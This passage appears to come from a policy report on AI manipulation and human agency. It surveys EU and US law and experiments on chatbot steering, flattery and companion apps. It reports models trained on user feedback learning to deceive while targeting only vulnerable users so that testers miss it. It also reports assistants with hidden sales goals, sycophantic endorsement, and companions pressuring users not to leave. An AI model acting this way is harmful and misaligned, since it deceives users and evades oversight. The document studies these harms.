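Purposefully manipulative techniques are designed, or objectively aim, to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy. They typically exploit cognitive biases or a person's situation. The ban also covers influence that people notice but can't resist, so it could apply to Klenk's guilt trip as well as hidden payments. The word "purposefully" is misleading, because no human needs to intend the manipulation. A system may learn it from training data or because it increases the reward in training. But the Commission excludes manipulation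 that is "merely incidental", as long as the provider has taken suitable precautions against significant harm that is reasonably likely.

Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the objective or effect of deceiving people. The Commission would probably not count a language model's hallucinations (false statements generated by mistake) if the provider has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive fields such as health. So a false deadline that the assistant produced once by mistake may fall outside the ban. But if the company trained the assistant to sell and it learned that false deadlines increase sales, the technique counts as deceptive even though no employee wrote one.

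**Material distortion** requires that the technique have the objective or effect of making people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. A likely effect is enough. The Commission borrows this test from EU consumer law, where authorities ask how an average consumer would react. The Court of Justice has accepted that the average consumer can have cognitive biases, and that even accurate information can mislead if a trader presents it badly. For personalised manipulation, authorities may look at one specific person instead, because an average consumer is of little use as a benchmark when each person gets a different message.

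The distortion must also "appreciably" impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, so a minor influence isn't enough. To make an informed decision, a person must know the available options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system may affect their own behaviour. On a strict view, few people who use a recommendation system have ever made such a decision, and a customer who doesn't know that a seller paid for the top position clearly hasn't.

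**Significant harm** can be physical, psychological or financial, and it can fall on someone other than the user. The Act doesn't define "significant", but the Commission lists factors such as the harm's severity, cumulative effects, duration and reversibility, and the number and vulnerability of the people affected. One of its examples is a wellness chatbot that encourages excessive exercise without rest or water, with a heart attack as the foreseeable result. Meaning well doesn't excuse a provider that took no precautions. A provider isn't responsible for harm from causes outside the system that it couldn't reasonably have foreseen, such as a crisis in the user's private life.

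The harm condition removes many manipulative systems from the ban. The Commission describes a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking, but concludes that the discomfort of quitting isn't significant harm. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would probably still object if the smokers hadn't agreed to the method, because it bypasses their judgement, even if for their own good. The Act protects autonomy only where its loss leads to significant harm.

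### Lawful persuasion

The Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, which the ban does not cover. Lawful persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but it must be open about the system's objectives and how it works, provide relevant and accurate information, and leave people able to judge for themselves. Consent can also affect whether a technique counts as manipulative. In the Commission's view, a language course that uses subliminal techniques is not manipulative if learners know about them and freely agree to them.

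In the Commission's examples, a company may analyse its customers' emotions to improve its service if they know about it, but it is manipulating them if it secretly infers their mood to offer them a higher price when they are most likely to pay. The Commission adds that advertising isn't inherently harmful manipulation, and that companies which comply with data protection and consumer law are less likely to engage in harmful manipulation.

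The standard for persuasion is so demanding that much advertising would fail it, because most advertisers don't explain their objectives or how their targeting works. But a practice that fails the standard is illegal under Article 5 only if it also meets the article's other conditions. Many practices fall between lawful persuasion and prohibited manipulation, and the secret mood pricing may well be one of them if each customer overpays by only a few euros.

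### Exploiting age, disability or hardship

Article 5(1)(b) protects people whose age, disability or specific social or economic situation makes them easier to influence. It also has four conditions, but one of them is exploiting such a vulnerability rather than using a listed technique. It doesn't require proof that the system impaired an informed decision, because the people it protects may be less able to make one. It still requires material distortion and significant harm.

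The Commission gives the example of a toy that offers children digital rewards for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture. Another example is an algorithm that targets people in poor postcodes with advertisements for predatory loans. The social or economic situation can be temporary, such as unemployment or heavy debt. But it has to be specific, so point (b) does not cover a company that targets people by the brand of phone they own, even though the brand can indicate their income.

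Loneliness isn't covered either, because anyone can be lonely. This matters for companion chatbots, whose most dependent users may be healthy adults of ordinary means. A provider that exploits their loneliness could still breach point (a), but the authority would also have to show that their decision-making was impaired.

Companies can also harm vulnerable groups without targeting them. The Commission doesn't automatically treat an accidentally biased system as exploitation, but it does if the company knows that the system unlawfully discriminates and that significant harm is likely, and does nothing to correct it. This gives companies an incentive to avoid finding out, although other duties in EU law make deliberate ignorance risky.

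### Four answers about a phone plan

The customer's request shows how far the ethical standard and the ban diverge.

In the first version, the assistant lists the three plans by price and explains that the cheapest has weaker coverage outside towns. The user may choose the 12-euro plan because of this explanation. The assistant has then influenced her by giving her a reason she can check.

Next, the assistant preselects the 9-euro plan, tells her it did so because she asked for the cheapest, and lets her change it with one tap. The default makes her more likely to keep that plan, but it follows her goal and she knows about it. Openly preselecting the 12-euro plan for its better coverage would be harder to defend, because it would replace her stated goal with someone else's idea of a good plan. The fault would be minor, though, since the assistant would explain its choice and she could change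 it with one tap.

In the third version, a seller pays to have the 15-euro plan put at the top, and the assistant doesn't mention the payment. The customer buys the plan and pays 360 euros over two years instead of 216, a loss of 144 euros. In the last version, the assistant tells her that the 15-euro price ends at midnight, so she stops comparing, buys the plan and loses the same amount.

Both answers fail the ethical standard on either reading. Both probably also meet most of the conditions for prohibition in Article 5(1)(a). The assistant gives misleading information, the customer makes a decision she would not otherwise have made, and she lacks the facts for an informed choice. But the article also requires significant harm, and 144 euros over two years is very unlikely to qualify for an ordinary customer.

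Small individual losses can still add up to a large total. If 100,000 customers lose 144 euros each, the sellers collect an extra 14.4 million euros. The Commission considers the number of people affected, but it also requires the effect on each person to be material and significant, so a company is safer under Article 5 if it takes a little from many people than if it takes a lot from a few.

The result changes if the assistant learns from the customer's messages that she is behind on rent and uses this to push her into a contract with an expensive phone on credit. Debt can be a specific economic situation under point (b), and the Commission accepts that a loss most people could tolerate may be significant for someone vulnerable.

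EU consumer law is better suited to the ordinary case. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which long predates the AI Act, lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances. One is falsely claiming that an offer is available only for a very limited time in order to get an immediate decision. Another, added in 2019, is providing search results without clearly disclosing that someone has paid for a higher ranking. Neither ban requires significant harm. The Court of Justice has also held that a false statement can be an unfair practice even if the trader took care to avoid it, which makes it harder for a company to blame a hallucination.

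| What the assistant does | Ethical standard | Article 5(1)(a) | EU consumer law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains three plans in order of price | Meets both readings | Allowed | Allowed |
| Openly preselects the cheapest | Meets both readings | Allowed | Allowed, though not for paid extras |
| Puts the dearest first, labelled "sponsored" | Meets only the weaker reading | Allowed | Allowed |
| Puts the dearest first without disclosing payment | Fails both | Probably escapes for lack of significant harm | Prohibited |
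| Displays a false deadline | Fails both | Probably escapes for lack of significant harm | Prohibited |

Consumer law protects people only when they deal with a trader as consumers. The AI Act's ban also covers people who aren't buying anything, such as a citizen whom a chatbot deceives about an election or an employee whom the company's software manipulates.

### Rules for platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA), another EU regulation, governs online platforms such as marketplaces and social networks. Article 25 prohibits them from designing their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. Designers call such tricks dark patterns. The article's examples include giving one choice more prominence, repeatedly asking for a choice the user has already made, and making it harder to cancel a service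 than to sign up. The European Commission also treats dark patterns as manipulative techniques under the AI Act, but only when significant harm is likely, a threshold the DSA does not have.

Article 25 of the DSA doesn't apply to practices that the consumer directive or the GDPR already covers, so consumer authorities still handle false deadlines. The smallest companies are also exempt. The article applies only to platforms, which the DSA defines as services that store information for their users and disseminate it to the public. A marketplace does this, so the article probably covers an assistant built into one. An assistant that answers a single customer privately is much harder to fit into the definition.

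The DSA relies on transparency and choice to regulate recommender systems, which are software that ranks or suggests content. A platform must explain the main criteria for its rankings in its terms and conditions, along with any options for changing them. If it offers several versions of a ranking, it must let users switch between them directly where the ranking appears. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer at least one version that isn't based on profiling. Platforms must also label advertisements where they appear and identify the advertiser.

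An alternative ranking gives users more control than a paragraph in the terms and conditions, which hardly anyone reads. But it only lets them refuse profiling, and the platform can still make the profiling-based version the default, so it mainly benefits people who already care enough to look for the switch. None of these rules requires a platform to rank in line with the user's own goals, as the strong reading would.

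The Commission plans to close some of the gaps with a Digital Fairness Act. It held a public consultation from July to October 2025 on subjects including dark patterns, addictive design and personalisation that exploits vulnerabilities, and its work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The Act would impose no duties until the European Parliament and the member states had agreed to it, which usually takes well over a year.

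### The American proposal on undisclosed aims

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has proposed a rule of thumb that is closer to the strong reading, though for very different political reasons. Its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) interprets section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* quotes the statement's central claim, that companies are likely to deceive people if they steer outputs "away from the objectives set by or reasonably expected by users" without an adequate disclaimer.

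The FTC argues that because companies market AI as a tool for solving problems, users reasonably expect it to pursue the task they give it as accurately as the technology allows. According to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, the agency cites one developer's finding that people accept outputs without further fact-checking more than 90 per cent of the time. Its proposal targets deliberate design choices and would not treat hallucinations alone as deceptive.

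Companies could avoid liability by disclosing their aims. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the disclosure must be prominent enough to change what users expect and can't be hidden in the terms of service. The DSA, by contrast, lets platforms explain their ranking criteria in their terms of service. Steptoe notes that the FTC gives little guidance on what disclosure would be enough.

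This approach works well for the phone customer. She set one objective and the assistant secretly pursued another. Her loss of 144 euros doesn't have to count as significant harm, because the deception only has to be material, meaning likely to affect her decision. However, ordinary deception law would probably reach the same result without a new statement, since a hidden payment for a ranking is a familiar form of deception.

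The FTC (2026) announcement concerns other cases, in which companies distort outputs for "undisclosed ideological objectives", and it criticises Colorado's AI law for apparently pushing companies to do so. The statement follows an executive order by President Trump, and in it the FTC argues that federal law may override state laws that require conduct it considers deceptive. In the European hiring experiment, the system that ignored gender and nationality was less accurate than the discriminatory one. Under the FTC's theory, selling the fairer system without explaining this difference could be deceptive. The provider could protect itself with a clear sentence about how the system works, which an employer would probably want to know anyway.

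Critics attack both the FTC's reasoning and its motive. Sayyed (2026), in comments published by the think tank TechFreedom, objects that the FTC assumes an implied promise of accuracy, though its own policy on deception requires it to prove one. When a claim's meaning isn't evident from its wording, the agency needs outside evidence of how reasonable consumers understand it. Such evidence should be easy to find for an assistant advertised as a way to save money, but much harder to find for a general chatbot that people use for poems, homework and marriage advice.

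The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital rights organisation, wants the FTC to withdraw the proposal. It argues that the proposal would violate the constitutional protection of free speech by making the FTC the judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough, and that the disclaimers make this worse. It also argues that the agency can't override state AI laws that Congress has left in place, and that the proposal's vague wording invites officials to informally pressure developers.

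The free speech objection is strongest for contested subjects. Anyone can check which of three phone plans is cheapest, but an official who decides whether a chatbot's account of a historical injustice is a "distortion" has to take a side. A statement limited to undisclosed payments and other commercial aims would avoid most of this difficulty and still protect the customer. The FTC had not adopted either version by mid-October 2026. According to Legal 500, the FTC still listed the statement as proposed at that time.

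## What experiments show about AI systems steering people

Some steering is deliberate, as when a seller pays to have his phone plan listed first. But an AI system can also steer people when nobody at the company has asked it to, because of how developers train it.

### How training can produce steering

Developers improve a chatbot partly by collecting reactions to its replies. Users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, paid raters choose the better of two replies, and an app records how long people keep chatting. Developers often use these reactions to train a preference model, a second model that predicts what people will like, and then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score higher. A reply gets the same score whether people liked it because it helped them or because it flattered them.

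Suppose a woman promised to help a friend move house but stayed in bed instead. She asks a chatbot whether she did anything wrong. In reply A, the chatbot tells her she let her friend down and suggests how to apologise. In reply B, it tells her she had every right to put her own rest first. A hundred people in her position get reply A, and another hundred get reply B.

| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
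| Press thumbs-up at once | 60 | 80 |
| Think a month later that the advice helped | 70 | 40 |

If the chatbot gives reply B in a share *p* of cases, the results per 100 users are:

approvals = 60 + 20p

people helped = 70 − 30p

Every increase in *p* raises approvals, so training on approvals pushes *p* towards 1, even though nobody told the chatbot to flatter anyone. If the chatbot starts by giving each reply half the time, approvals rise from 70 to 80 and the company's figures look better, but the number of people it helps falls from 55 to 40.

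The company could include the user's later answer in the score. If that answer has weight *w* and the thumbs-up has weight 1 − *w*, reply A scores higher whenever *w* is above 0.4. But the later answer takes a month to arrive, while a thumbs-up takes seconds, and most users would probably ignore the question.

Training on clicks or time spent has the same weakness, and it can also reward a system for changing what users want. A news app can increase reading time by finding articles that suit a reader, but also by showing her alarming headlines for weeks until she wants to check the news every hour. By then the app is giving her what she wants, so asking whether she is satisfied won't reveal the problem.

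In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) deliberately produced manipulation by training models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out replies and becomes more likely to repeat those that score well. Simulated users gave the scores. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to target them and behaved properly with everyone else.

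Such targeting can raise a system's average approval. Suppose 2 per cent of users are vulnerable, and an honest reply gets 60 approvals per 100 users of either kind, while a manipulative one gets 90 per 100 from vulnerable users and 20 per 100 from the rest. Manipulating everyone would lower the average to about 21, but manipulating only the vulnerable users would raise it to 60.6. The behaviour is also hard to find, because a tester who reads fifty random conversations has more than a one-in-three chance of seeing no vulnerable user.

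The experiment used simulated users, so it shows that training on feedback can produce manipulation, but not how often commercial training does. In most experiments with real people, researchers tell a chatbot to steer participants and measure whether they follow. These experiments don't test the effects of training.

### An assistant with a hidden goal

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about either money or emotional problems. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. In the emotional scenarios, the good option was to deal actively with the problem, and the harmful ones included withdrawing and blaming oneself. Participants rated the options, talked to an AI assistant and rated them again.

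The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three assistants. The first was neutral and aimed to benefit the user. The second had a secret instruction to push a harmful option, and the third had the same kind of instruction plus a set of tactics from the psychology of manipulation.

In the money scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 61 per cent of cases with the second assistant, 60 per cent with the third and 28 per cent with the neutral one. (The paper's abstract gives 36 per cent for the neutral assistant, which would still be much lower than the other two.) In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 42, 42 and 13 per cent.

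The tactics therefore barely increased the number of harmful switches. A regulator could search a company's instructions for known manipulation techniques and find none, even though one sentence about which product to favour had caused the harmful switches.

Most participants called the manipulative assistants helpful. In the money scenarios, 13 per cent of those with the second assistant and 29 per cent of those with the third mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked.

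People who used the neutral assistant switched to the best option in 28 per cent of emotional cases, about twice as often as people who used the other two assistants, and to a harmful option in only 13 per cent. In financial cases, 32 per cent switched to the best option, but nearly as many switched to a harmful one. Evidently, an assistant given honest aims can still give poor financial advice. The experiment had no group that decided without an assistant, so some participants might have changed their minds just from looking at the options twice.

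Participants could not lose money in the experiment, and people may be more careful when their money is at risk. The researchers also excluded people whose health made them vulnerable to distress, some of whom might have been easier to manipulate.

### Persuasion and the number of claims

In Sabour's experiment, the researchers knew which option was best, but studies of political persuasion usually measure only whether people changed their minds. That doesn't prove manipulation, because someone who drops her opposition to a policy after learning a true and relevant fact has made a better-informed choice.

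*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest contest described here so far, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI system or a human, and rated it again. They did not know whether they were talking to an AI system or a human. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

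The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. The best in the expert groups could win £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition. They chose the topics and prepared for about eight hours.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
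| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of these debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Speed seems to explain most of the lead. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human speed and length, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. They also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of about 37.

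Across the human and AI groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether they felt their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also linked as strongly as accurate ones to participants feeling they had learned a lot.

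This makes it hard to classify the result as either informing or manipulating people. The researchers had told the AI systems to persuade by providing information, and some models were more accurate on average than the humans, while others were far less accurate. But 37 claims in a typical 14-minute conversation is one every 23 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to check them. Someone persuaded by the number of arguments hasn't weighed them, even if they are all true.

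Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which chatbots talked people out of conspiracy theories and others in which they talked people into them. They also cite a 2026 study by Luettgau and colleagues, which found that conversations with AI raise political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet. An AI system that answers a voter's questions accurately supports her agency even if she ends up changing her vote.

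In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat on another subject, a conversation with the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and a conversation with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which the researchers could no longer distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation. A single conversation therefore seems unlikely to change someone's politics permanently, but it may be enough to affect a vote or a purchase soon afterwards. The experiments didn't test the effect of talking to the same system every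 day.

Paid participants also have a reason to sit through 14 minutes of argument, whereas an ordinary user can close the window. The persuaders were all strangers, and a friend or family doctor might do better than a stranger trying to win a prize.

### Selling without saying so

An AI assistant that sells products has an easier task than one that argues about politics, because the customer has come for a recommendation. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 American e-book readers chose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either a search engine or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so people choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book 20 per cent of the time.

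Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which ones. The detection score is the average share of the books each person named that were correct, with zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, placed near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, placed first with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
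| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, with instructions to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Placement alone had little effect, and the difference between the chatbot and the search engine was not statistically significant. This is somewhat reassuring about rankings, but people have their own taste in books. Order may matter more when the options are hard to tell apart, such as three similar phone plans.

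Chatbots instructed to persuade praised the sponsored books lavishly, but the praise didn't predict what people chose. Choices were more closely linked to how the chatbot treated the other books, which it described flatly or with warnings. The chatbots rarely made things up, so a rule against false statements would miss most of this steering. A chatbot can mention a real drawback of one book and omit the same drawback of another. The link between people's choices and the treatment of the other books doesn't prove that one caused the other, because the chatbots chose their own tactics as each conversation developed.

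The result for labels is the most awkward for lawmakers, because EU platform rules and the FTC's proposal both rely on disclosure. More than half of participants chose a promoted book even though they knew the chatbot would promote some books and saw which ones. That share was 5.7 percentage points lower than without labels, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the figures are compatible with anything from no reduction to one of about 12 points, and the researchers tested the labels on a new group of people two weeks after the first experiment. Labels may help a little, but they clearly don't bring choices back to the level of the search engine.

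It is less clear whether the steering left anyone worse off. Participants could keep their book or swap it for a dollar, and 30 to 39 per cent kept it, with no significant differences between groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots had created real interest in the books. But most people in every group preferred the dollar, so the test may be too crude to detect regret. When participants learned which books had been sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups and by about 1 in the search group.

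The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse on average than the others. The participants lost some control over their choice, but probably no money. The EU's ban on manipulation requires significant harm, so that loss of control would carry little weight under it. Real sellers, however, will promote whatever earns them the most, and they can tailor their promotions to what the customer has revealed about herself.

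### Flattery

Chatbots can show sycophancy, or excessive agreement and flattery, without being instructed to. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in 11 models by counting how often their replies endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. The models did so 49 per cent more often than people. The study also tested models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time on average. These tests date from March to August 2025, and newer models may flatter more or less.

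Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested the effect. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people had an eight-round conversation with a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives.

After the real conversations, people who had talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined dilemmas. Telling participants that the reply came from an AI system or from a person did not significantly change these effects, nor did making its tone warmer or cooler.

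In the real conversations, people rated flattering replies 9 per cent higher in quality and were 13 per cent more inclined to use the chatbot again after getting them. This preference is why people choose reply B in the example of the friend who was moving house. Training a model on such ratings will make it flatter users more, and a developer who removes the flattery may lose customers.

The third experiment had no neutral chatbot for comparison, partly because people tended to take neutral replies as approval. According to the preprint, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) published under the same title, one chatbot had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other had to treat them as the opposite, whatever the user had done. Some participants had presumably behaved well, so the critical chatbot would have misled them. The experiment therefore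 shows that a chatbot's verdict influences people, but not how much of the difference between the two groups came from flattery and how much from criticism. The imagined dilemmas are better evidence that flattery misleads, because the forum's users had judged the behaviour in them to be wrong.

The experiments also measured intentions after a single session. But *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five studies of 3,075 people in total, one of which lasted three weeks. Flattering chatbots made people feel understood in a way they mostly associate with close friends and family, and this changed how they approached those relationships. The paper's explanation is that being understood without effort raises the standard by which people judge one another, so a friend who is tired or disagrees compares badly.

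### Companion apps that won't say goodbye

Companion apps offer friendship or romance with an AI character, and most earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what six of these apps do when a user tries to leave. In 200 conversations per app, a language model played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply used emotional pressure.

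PolyBuzz did so in 59 per cent of cases, Talkie in 57, Replika in 31, Character.ai in 26.5 and Chai in 13.5, an average of 37 per cent. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellbeing app from a company with a public-benefit mission, never did it, so a companion app can evidently let users leave.

De Freitas and colleagues conclude that some platforms exploit the moment when users say goodbye, but their audit can't establish that anyone planned this. A model could learn to discourage users from leaving from being trained to increase the time they spend with it, or from fiction in which characters beg each other to stay. The effect on the user is the same whether or not anyone planned it, but a company that didn't plan the behavior can still test for it and remove it.

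To test whether the pressure works, researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with an AI companion the researchers had built, and then say goodbye. The companion gave one of six replies at random. After a plain farewell, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. When the companion said "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Guilt worked less well, with "I exist solely for you, remember?" and a plea to stay keeping people for 42 seconds.

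The published claim of a 14-fold increase in engagement appears to refer to the number of messages. Measured by time, the largest increase was about sixfold, or 82 seconds. People stayed out of curiosity after the hint of one more thing, and some wrote back out of anger after the other replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had written again, and in three-quarters of them people repeated that they wanted to leave. Many remained polite even though the machine was ignoring them.

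This is closer to manipulation than anything in the political experiments, since the person has already decided to leave and the reply gives her no reason to reconsider. But it may also hurt the company, because in another of the experiments the same tactics made people more inclined to give up the app and speak badly of it. Competition is therefore more likely to reduce clingy goodbyes than flattery, which users reward.

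The evidence on attachment is weaker than the evidence on delays of a minute or so. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) reports that in a four-week randomised study by Fang and colleagues, the kind of chatbot use that participants were assigned had no significant effect. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, but this may be because lonely people use chatbots more. De Freitas and colleagues also cite their own earlier work, in which AI companions relieved loneliness. Companions could both relieve loneliness and add to it, if they comfort people in the evening but leave them with fewer reasons to go out.

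### What happens in ordinary conversations

Experiments show what AI systems can do to people under conditions that researchers choose. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines how often something similar happens in ordinary use, based on 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Anthropic employs two of the paper's four authors.

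Researchers looked for conversations with Claude that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. They call this disempowerment "potential" because a transcript seldom shows what the person believes or does afterwards. In some severe cases, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. In others, users repeatedly asked it what to write to a romantic partner and apparently sent its messages word for word.

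Severe potential for false beliefs, the most common severe type, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean about 76,000 such conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5 per cent of those about health, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software development. The problem can therefore be considerable among people who ask for personal advice, even when the overall average is low.

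Signs that harm had happened were rarer. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, a user seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, and in 0.018 per cent a user had done something that didn't fit their values. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, since few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice went wrong.

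Users gave more thumbs-up than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. This finding comes from a separate set of conversations on which users had chosen to give feedback, and such users may not be typical, but it agrees with Cheng's experiments. Sharma and colleagues also found that a preference model used in training, meant to reward helpful, honest and harmless replies, sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher. They add that people may like to defer to someone, which isn't always a fault, since a person who asks for a complete draft of a difficult letter may know exactly what she wants to say.

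The share of such conversations in the feedback data rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unknown, but a change in who gives feedback could explain it.

Anthropic had an interest in low figures, but it also published several unwelcome ones. Another version of Claude rated the conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe, and in a test more than 95 per cent of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. That standard is lenient, because a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". Outsiders can't repeat the analysis, because only Anthropic has the conversations.

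### Scoring support for agency

A benchmark, a standard set of test questions for AI models, avoids the problem of access because anyone can put the same questions to every model. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests whether an assistant asks clarifying questions, avoids manipulating the user's values, corrects misinformation, leaves important decisions to the user, encourages learning and maintains social boundaries. Language models write the simulated users' questions, check them and score the answers.

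The assistants gave low to moderate support for agency, and this varied widely between developers and between behaviours. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation. A company that chose an assistant by its total score could therefore pick the one most likely to try to change its customers' values. More capable models were not consistently better, nor were those with more training in following instructions, so developers can't expect the problem to disappear as models improve.

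Later tests are narrower. Cheng's measure counts only endorsements of the user's actions. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored the general advice questions, and human raters confirmed that it could distinguish clear approval from clear disapproval. It was unreliable on implicit approval, so the main results exclude those replies. However, a chatbot that helps with a bad plan without comment may do as much harm as one that praises it. Sharma and colleagues have published their rating instructions, which other developers could apply to their own conversations.

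Using a language model as the judge makes it practical to score thousands of replies, but the judge may share the faults of the models it scores. Preference models already favour some disempowering replies, and a judge with similar training could do the same. Using human raters wouldn't fully solve this problem, since participants in Cheng's experiments rated flattering replies higher.

All three measures also score what the assistant wrote, but agency concerns what the user can do afterwards. An assistant that asks four clarifying questions about a phone plan may score well and still push the customer to accept the first offer she sees. Developers could check their scores by asking a random sample of users, a month later, whether they still agree with their decisions. Even with few answers, they would learn whether users of higher-scoring models have fewer regrets.

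## How the requirement differs from technical oversight methods

The requirement of human agency and oversight concerns who must have the authority to judge an AI system and intervene, and on whose behalf they use that authority. A technical oversight method supplies information about a system or changes how the system behaves. For example, a benchmark can show that an assistant tries to change its users' values, but it doesn't stop the assistant or give anyone the authority to stop it.

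Technical monitoring can exist without the authority to act on it, and vice versa. Suppose a recruiting company installs a monitor that flags every wrong rejection, but the alerts go to an engineer at the software supplier who has no say in hiring. The rejections still go out. Conversely, a minister may have the authority to suspend a benefits system but see only the total it paid out last month.

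The same method can also serve different people. A shop could use a monitor to find conversations in which its assistant misled customers. It could use almost the same software to find hesitant customers for a salesperson to phone.

The framework of Gaube and colleagues requires a human overseer but treats the overseer's tools as optional. Technical compliance checks can easily overlook the overseer. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists ways to verify that a system meets the oversight requirement, such as confirming that an operator can take control at any time and that users can switch AI functions off. The minister's system would pass the first check. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) similarly argues that keeping a log can provide evidence of oversight under Article 14 but doesn't fulfil the duty. A log that nobody can interpret doesn't help an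 overseer.

### Debate as help for a weaker judge

Scalable oversight aims to let people, or weaker AI systems, supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In debate, the best-known version, two AI systems defend opposing answers to a question and a judge gives a verdict, which developers can use for training. Debate relies on the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. Its main weakness is that a capable debater may learn to exploit the judge's biases.

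*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well. A typical question was whether American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only supported exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued the two sides in three short turns each, and non-expert judges answered before and after reading the debate. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the subject, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

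Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. In a comparison group, each judge questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, right or wrong, and accuracy did not change significantly (51.3 per cent before, 48.8 per cent after).

The improvement is modest. Guessing between two possible answers is right half the time, so the judges began below chance and ended less than eight percentage points above it. Some of the gain could come from judges who gave up a false belief without learning which answer was true. After the debate, they still chose the wrong answer about 42% of the time, which is far too often for an overseer who decides insulin doses.

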